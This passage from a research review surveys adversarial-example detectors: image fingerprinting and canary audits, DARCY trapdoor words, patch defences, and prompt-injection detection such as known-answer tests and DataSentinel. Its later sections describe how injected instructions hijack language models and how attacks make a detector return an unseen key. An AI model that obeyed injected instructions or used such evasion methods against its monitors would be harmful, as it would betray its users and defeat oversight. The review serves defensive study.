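| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with further refinement | L-infinity, 8/255 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 46.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | L2, 3.0 | 2.7% | 2.4% | 62.0% |

The detection rate of about 39 per cent on CIFAR-10 comes from a harder test than the rates above 90 per cent in earlier papers. On the same dataset, four simpler detectors caught at most 0.6 per cent of adversarial examples when each faced an attack on its own score. The 39 per cent result is plausible given Tramèr's reduction, since it implies a classifier with only about 27 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255, well below what researchers had already achieved.

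The detection rate may still be an overestimate, because each attack had to produce a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. Lowering the false-positive rate also reduces detection considerably. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the verifier caught only 21.5 per cent of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10.

Against the L2 attack, the detector did worse than guessing on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It had trained only on L-infinity attacks, but the size of the budget probably matters as well. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of

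(8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.7.

The L2 attack could move the image by up to 3.0, further than any of the L-infinity attacks could. For an STL-10 image at its full size of 96 × 96 pixels, which has 27,648 values, the same calculation gives a limit of 5.2 for the L-infinity attacks. The L2 attack could not move these images as far, which may be why the detector caught 62 per cent of its images.

The verifier's protection came almost entirely from training on adaptive attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far omitted this training, the AUC against PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 82 to 1 per cent. They also recorded patterns of internal activity typical of each class and used them to make the training examples more deceptive. These patterns made the verifier more accurate on ordinary images but did not improve detection. Without them, the average AUC against PGD rose from 79 to 83 per cent.

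### Auditing with canaries

A robustness test can also mislead by averaging over images. If an attack fools a classifier on 37 per cent of images, that figure does not show how small a change would fool it on the most fragile ones. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) propose a way to look for such weak spots, borrowing from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual records in the training data and test how much a model reveals about them.

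Their canaries are training images with deliberately wrong labels. The auditor first trains a reference network on the original data and uses it to estimate which images a small change could most easily push into another class. The auditor then replaces each of these images' correct label with the wrong class to which the reference network assigns the highest probability. For example, a photograph of a truck might be labeled "car", with its pixels unchanged.

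The auditor then trains a new network with the defence under test and checks which canaries it has learned with the wrong label. For each one, the auditor searches for a small change that makes the network return the correct class. For example, if the network classifies the photograph of the truck as a car, the auditor looks for a slightly altered version that it classifies as a truck.

Jung and Szyller tested three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and canaries making up 1 per cent of the training images.

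| Defence | Ordinary images successfully attacked | Canaries learned with the wrong label | Learned canaries restored to the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

The defences look almost equally good on ordinary images but differ clearly on the canaries. Many canaries also needed much less than the full budget to be restored. With Madry training, half the budget was enough for 61 per cent of them.

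Jung and Szyller also audited two defences that certify a radius around each image, a mathematical guarantee that no change within it can alter the classification. With randomised smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. With CROWN-IBP, a method that calculates limits on the network's outputs, the averages were 0.0459 and 0.0090. The search never restored a canary within its certified radius, so the guarantees held, but they covered only a very small region around each canary.

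The 91 per cent figure applies to the canaries, not to images in general. The auditor picked images that seemed easy to push into another class, then trained the network to give them wrong labels that differ from those of similar images, so it is not surprising that a small change restores the correct answer. The main comparison is with ordinary images, which does not separate the effect of the wrong labels from the effect of the choice of images. Comparing the canaries with the same images under their correct labels would help.

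The audit also requires training a new network, which may differ from the one in use, so its results are better evidence about a training method than about any particular network. With Madry training, adding the canaries lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 84.2 to 81.2 per cent.

Jung and Szyller tested robust classifiers, not detectors. An auditor who applied their method to fingerprints or trapdoors would have to find altered canaries that also escape the detector. That search would face the same conflict between two aims that caused the first five attacks on fingerprints to fail, so a weak attack could still make the detector look robust.

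## Experiments on text, adversarial patches and language models

The image attacks described so far spread a faint change over many pixels. Other attacks can be plainly visible, such as adding words to a text or holding a printed pattern up to a camera. Researchers have tried embedded references against both, and against hostile instructions hidden in text that a language model reads.

### Trapdoor words

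A universal trigger is a short phrase that, when added to almost any text, makes a text classifier return the attacker's chosen class. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, give the example of a film-review classifier that rates "this movie is awesome" as positive but "zoning zoombie this movie is awesome" as negative. On one collection of reviews, two-word triggers cut a network's accuracy to below 2 per cent. The attack starts from a neutral phrase such as "the the the" and repeatedly replaces its words with others that lower the loss for the chosen class across many texts.

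DARCY plants phrases for this search to find, using the same kind of training as image trapdoors. It then trains a second network to recognise trapdoored texts from the classifier's last layer, instead of comparing inputs with an average signature.

Random noise was good enough for image trapdoors, but words already have meanings. "Awful" would be a poor trapdoor for the class "positive", because the classifier would have to learn two contradictory things about it. DARCY therefore searches for suitable words:

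1. It trains the classifier for a single pass through the data.
2. For each class, it samples candidate words whose numerical representations are close to those of the trapdoors already chosen for that class and far from those of the other classes' trapdoors.
3. It adds each candidate to texts from the other classes and keeps the word that moves the classifier's output furthest from what is typical of those classes.
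4. It repeats the last two steps until every class has enough trapdoors.

Finding five words per class took 14 seconds for film reviews with a 19,000-word vocabulary. Words picked at random sometimes reduced the classifier's accuracy when the owner embedded them strongly during training.

Against attackers who ignored the defence, DARCY had an AUC of 99 per cent in most tests and an average false-positive rate below 1 per cent. Le and colleagues then varied what the attacker knew and did.

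| Attacker | Detection with one trapdoor per class | Detection with more trapdoors per class |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know of the trapdoors, but skips the 20 best words at each step | 2–51% in seven of eight tests | 85–100% with five |
| Knows that trapdoors exist and trains an imitation of the detector | Almost 0% | About 90% in most cases with more than five, above 98% with ten |
| Has the detector itself | Falls sharply | Falls sharply |

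In the eighth test in the first row, a detector with a single trapdoor caught 88 per cent of attacks but also flagged 80 per cent of ordinary texts. With five trapdoors, false-positive rates ranged from 0.1 to 9.3 per cent.

With one trapdoor per class, the secret was as easy to infer as it had been for images. Extra trapdoors helped much more than they did on MNIST. Le and colleagues explain that repeated attacks kept ending at the same few trapdoors, so the attacker never learned about the others. An attack that searched more widely might reveal more of them.

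The trapdoors also don't account for all of the detection. Le and colleagues tested a baseline without trapdoors, in which the owner attacks the classifier, collects the triggers and trains a detector on them. Against the attacker who skips the best words, five trapdoors caught more attacks than this baseline in seven of eight tests, but on film reviews with the language model BERT, the baseline caught 95 per cent and the trapdoors 85 per cent.

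Peng, He and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, searched for triggers that the detector classifies as ordinary text. On three text datasets, DARCY's AUC fell to between 49 and 69 per cent. When it protected a convolutional network, DARCY caught at most 9 per cent of these attacks, compared with more than 99 per cent of ordinary trigger attacks. In one test with BERT it still caught every attack, but only because it flagged every ordinary text too. Peng and colleagues call their attack black-box, but their algorithm takes the detector as an input. Their results therefore belong in the last row of the table and don't show what an attacker could do without access to the detector.

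### Patches that test for patches

An object-detection model draws boxes around the things it recognises in an image, such as people and cars, and gives each box a score. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes the model miss the person carrying it or mistake them for something else. The attacker can change the pixels inside the patch by any amount but cannot change the rest of the image.

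Feng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, defend against adversarial patches by adding patches of their own. The first kind, a canary, is a small picture of an object that is out of place in the scene, such as a zebra. (It is unrelated to the mislabelled training images that Jung and Szyller call canaries.) Feng and colleagues adjust its pixels until the model recognises it in ordinary images but misses it near an adversarial patch. If the model fails to find the zebra, the defence raises an alarm. The second kind, a woodpecker, starts as random noise, which they adjust to counteract the attack. If a person appears in the output only after the defence adds the woodpecker, an adversarial patch was probably hiding that person.

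The canary test resembles fingerprinting in that the defender changes the input and checks for a known response. Fingerprinting trains the network to suit the perturbations, whereas the canary test trains the patches to suit an unchanged network. The weights therefore contain no trace of the patches, and the owner can replace the patches without retraining the model. However, training the patches requires examples of an attack, between 16 and 120 adversarial images in these experiments, while fingerprinting requires none.

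The defence also needs a rule for where to put its patches. An attack that hides a person usually still leaves a box for them, with a score too low for the model to report. YOLOv8, one of the tested models, discards boxes that score below 0.25, so the defence searches for boxes between 0.05 and 0.25 and places a patch on or beside them. If it finds none, it accepts the image. An attacker could try to suppress these boxes too, but in a test on 40 images this required patches nearly five times as large, slightly bigger on average than the person or object they were hiding.

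Feng and colleagues first tested the defence against attackers who ignored it, using 8,760 adversarial images, including 1,960 photographs of people holding printed patches. They report the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of attacks caught and the share of alarms that are real. Canary and woodpecker together scored 0.964 and wrongly flagged 5.5 per cent of 6,071 ordinary images. If each ordinary image counts once, these figures imply that the defence caught about 97 per cent of attacks. It scored 0.947 on attacks it had not been trained on. A competing method that learns to recognise adversarial patches directly scored 0.828 on the kinds of attack it was trained on and 0.037 on others.

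The false-positive rate is high for use on a camera feed. The defence can process about ten frames a second, so if the frames resembled the test images, it would raise a false alarm roughly every two seconds.

The next attacker knew the model, the defence and every canary and woodpecker in use. Feng and colleagues optimised an adversarial patch for each of 488 images, aiming both to hide a person and to evade the defence.

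| Defence | Possible patterns | Images on which the attack evaded the defence | Computing time for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One canary in a fixed position | 1 | 338 (69%) | 381 hours |
| One of three canaries, on the left or right | 6 | 0 | 906 hours |
| One woodpecker in a fixed position | 1 | 228 (47%) | 333 hours |
| One woodpecker, on the left or right | 2 | 0 | 434 hours |

Despite the two zeros, an attacker must have some chance against a random draw. According to the table, an attacker who prepares only for the woodpecker on the left succeeds on 228 images when the defence chooses the left. That happens half the time, so the attacker should get past the defence on about 114 of the 488 images, or 23 per cent. Preparing for one of the six canary patterns should work on about 56 images, or 12 per cent.

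The likely explanation is how Feng and colleagues count success. They write that an attack has to work against every pattern to evade the defence completely, so a patch that evades one of two woodpeckers counts as a failure. If so, the zeros show that their search found no patch that beats all the patterns at once. The chance of evading a single draw would be a better measure of the protection.

Their search also had to hide the person while satisfying up to six canaries. Conflicting aims like these made the first five attacks on fingerprints fail, and a better search might do better here too.

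### A question with a known answer

Language models often read text that their users did not write, such as web pages and emails. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in that text, and the model follows it instead of doing what the user asked.

Known-answer detection, which Yohei Nakajima proposed in 2022, uses a language model's tendency to follow instructions in its input to detect such instructions. Before the main model sees a text, the defender gives it to a second language model with an instruction to repeat a secret key, for instance "DGDSGNH", and ignore everything that follows. If the model returns the key, the text presumably contained nothing that overrode the defender's instruction. If the key is missing, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text, and the defender rejects the text.

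The test needs a detection model that is easy to distract, so *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) trains this model to be more vulnerable to prompt injection. Training alternates between two steps. The first searches for wording that makes the detection model return the key while the main model still obeys the injected instruction. The second updates the detection model so that it fails to return the key on these texts but still returns it on clean ones. Three rounds took about three hours on one graphics card.

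Training a model to resist prompt injection, by contrast, makes it a poor detector. When Liu and colleagues ran known-answer detection with models that other researchers had trained this way, it missed 95 to 99 per cent of attacks designed to evade it. Of those attacks, 4 to 5 per cent then succeeded in controlling the main model.

Against nine existing attacks, DataSentinel usually missed no attempts and never missed more than 7 per cent. It raised one false alarm on 700 clean texts. Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who had the weights of both models and the wording of the test, but not the key. They wrote two of these attacks by hand, and DataSentinel caught every attempt. A third attack optimised the whole text over 50 steps, with a new random key at each step. DataSentinel missed at most 6 per cent of this attack's attempts on six of seven tasks, but 87 per cent on the seventh.

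Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues soon found a much more effective attack, also written by hand, in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025). Their attacker knows the wording of the test but has neither the weights nor the key. DataSentinel detected between 1 and 13 per cent of the attempts for six kinds of injected task, and 53.5 per cent for the seventh, summarisation, which was also the task used in its training.

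The attack works because the detection model receives the key and the attacker's text in the same prompt. A suitable text can therefore make the model return a key the attacker has never seen. This happened about 95 per cent of the time with 500 different random keys, so drawing a new key for every text would not have helped.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that DataSentinel's training made the model worse at detecting these attacks, since the same model without that training missed only 5 to 12 per cent of them. But without the training, the model also flagged 79 to 100 per cent of clean texts. A detector that flags nearly everything will miss few attacks, so the comparison doesn't show that the training did harm.

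Even static results for such detectors may not carry over to new kinds of text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen other prompt-injection detectors at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. One detector caught 95 per cent of attacks in a collection of emails, tables and code, but only 2 per cent of those in the outputs of software tools.

### Where the comparison with classifiers ends

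DataSentinel performed worst when the user's task and the injected task were both sentiment analysis, judging whether a text is positive or negative. It missed 87 per cent of those attacks. An attacker who wants a different verdict on a review can change the review itself instead of giving the model a new task, which leaves no instruction for the detection model to follow. The DataSentinel paper describes this case as an ordinary adversarial example and acknowledges that its method is not suited to it.

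In the other cases, the attack has little in common with crossing a decision boundary. An adversarial image stays close to a natural one and makes the classifier err at the task it was already doing, whereas an injected instruction can be any length and changes which task the model performs. Because the instruction has no perturbation budget, a result such as Tramèr's, which relates detection at one distance to classification at half that distance, does not apply.

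Known-answer detection also differs from a fingerprint test in that it checks whether a text contains something the model will obey, not whether the text is typical of real data. It may flag a harmless email that tells the reader to reply by Friday, and accept a hostile text that contains no instruction. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 991 hostile texts, 390 of them without an explicit instruction, aimed at models that browse the web. They tested twelve detectors for text and images, including DataSentinel, and found that the detectors largely failed on attacks without explicit instructions.

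Two newer uses of honeypots in language models add little evidence on detection. *Training with Honeypots* makes a model more likely to give useless answers when an attack succeeds, but does not flag the attack. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes decoy tools for language-model agents. The code passes 20 unit tests, which check that it runs as intended, but the paper's main comparison of detectors does not yet include the decoys.

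### Fresh draws and fixed secrets

Randomness made the defensive patches harder to evade but did not help known-answer detection. A printed adversarial patch stays the same whichever defensive pattern is drawn, so the attacker has to prepare for all the patterns or guess which one will be used. In known-answer detection, the model processes the injected text and the key together, so the text's effect can depend on the key, and drawing a new key is then of little use.

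None of these experiments directly compares a pattern drawn afresh for each image with one chosen once and kept secret. Feng and colleagues compared random patterns with a single pattern that the attacker knew. A fixed secret pattern might have worked just as well as random ones at first. With six equally likely patterns, an attacker who prepares perfectly for one of them has a one-in-six chance on the first attempt against either defence. If the pattern is fixed, the attacker can then try the others in turn and, after at most six attempts, will have a patch that always works. Drawing again for every image prevents the attacker from learning which pattern comes next, but still leaves a one-in-six chance each time.

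Which is better depends on how often the attacker has to succeed. Suppose an adversarial patch evades the woodpecker on the left but not the one on the right, and the defence picks a side at random for each image, independently and with equal probability. An attacker who walks past a camera for ten frames has to evade the defence in every frame, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. An attacker who needs only one success can keep resubmitting the same image, which is the weakness of fresh draws that Lucas and colleagues described.
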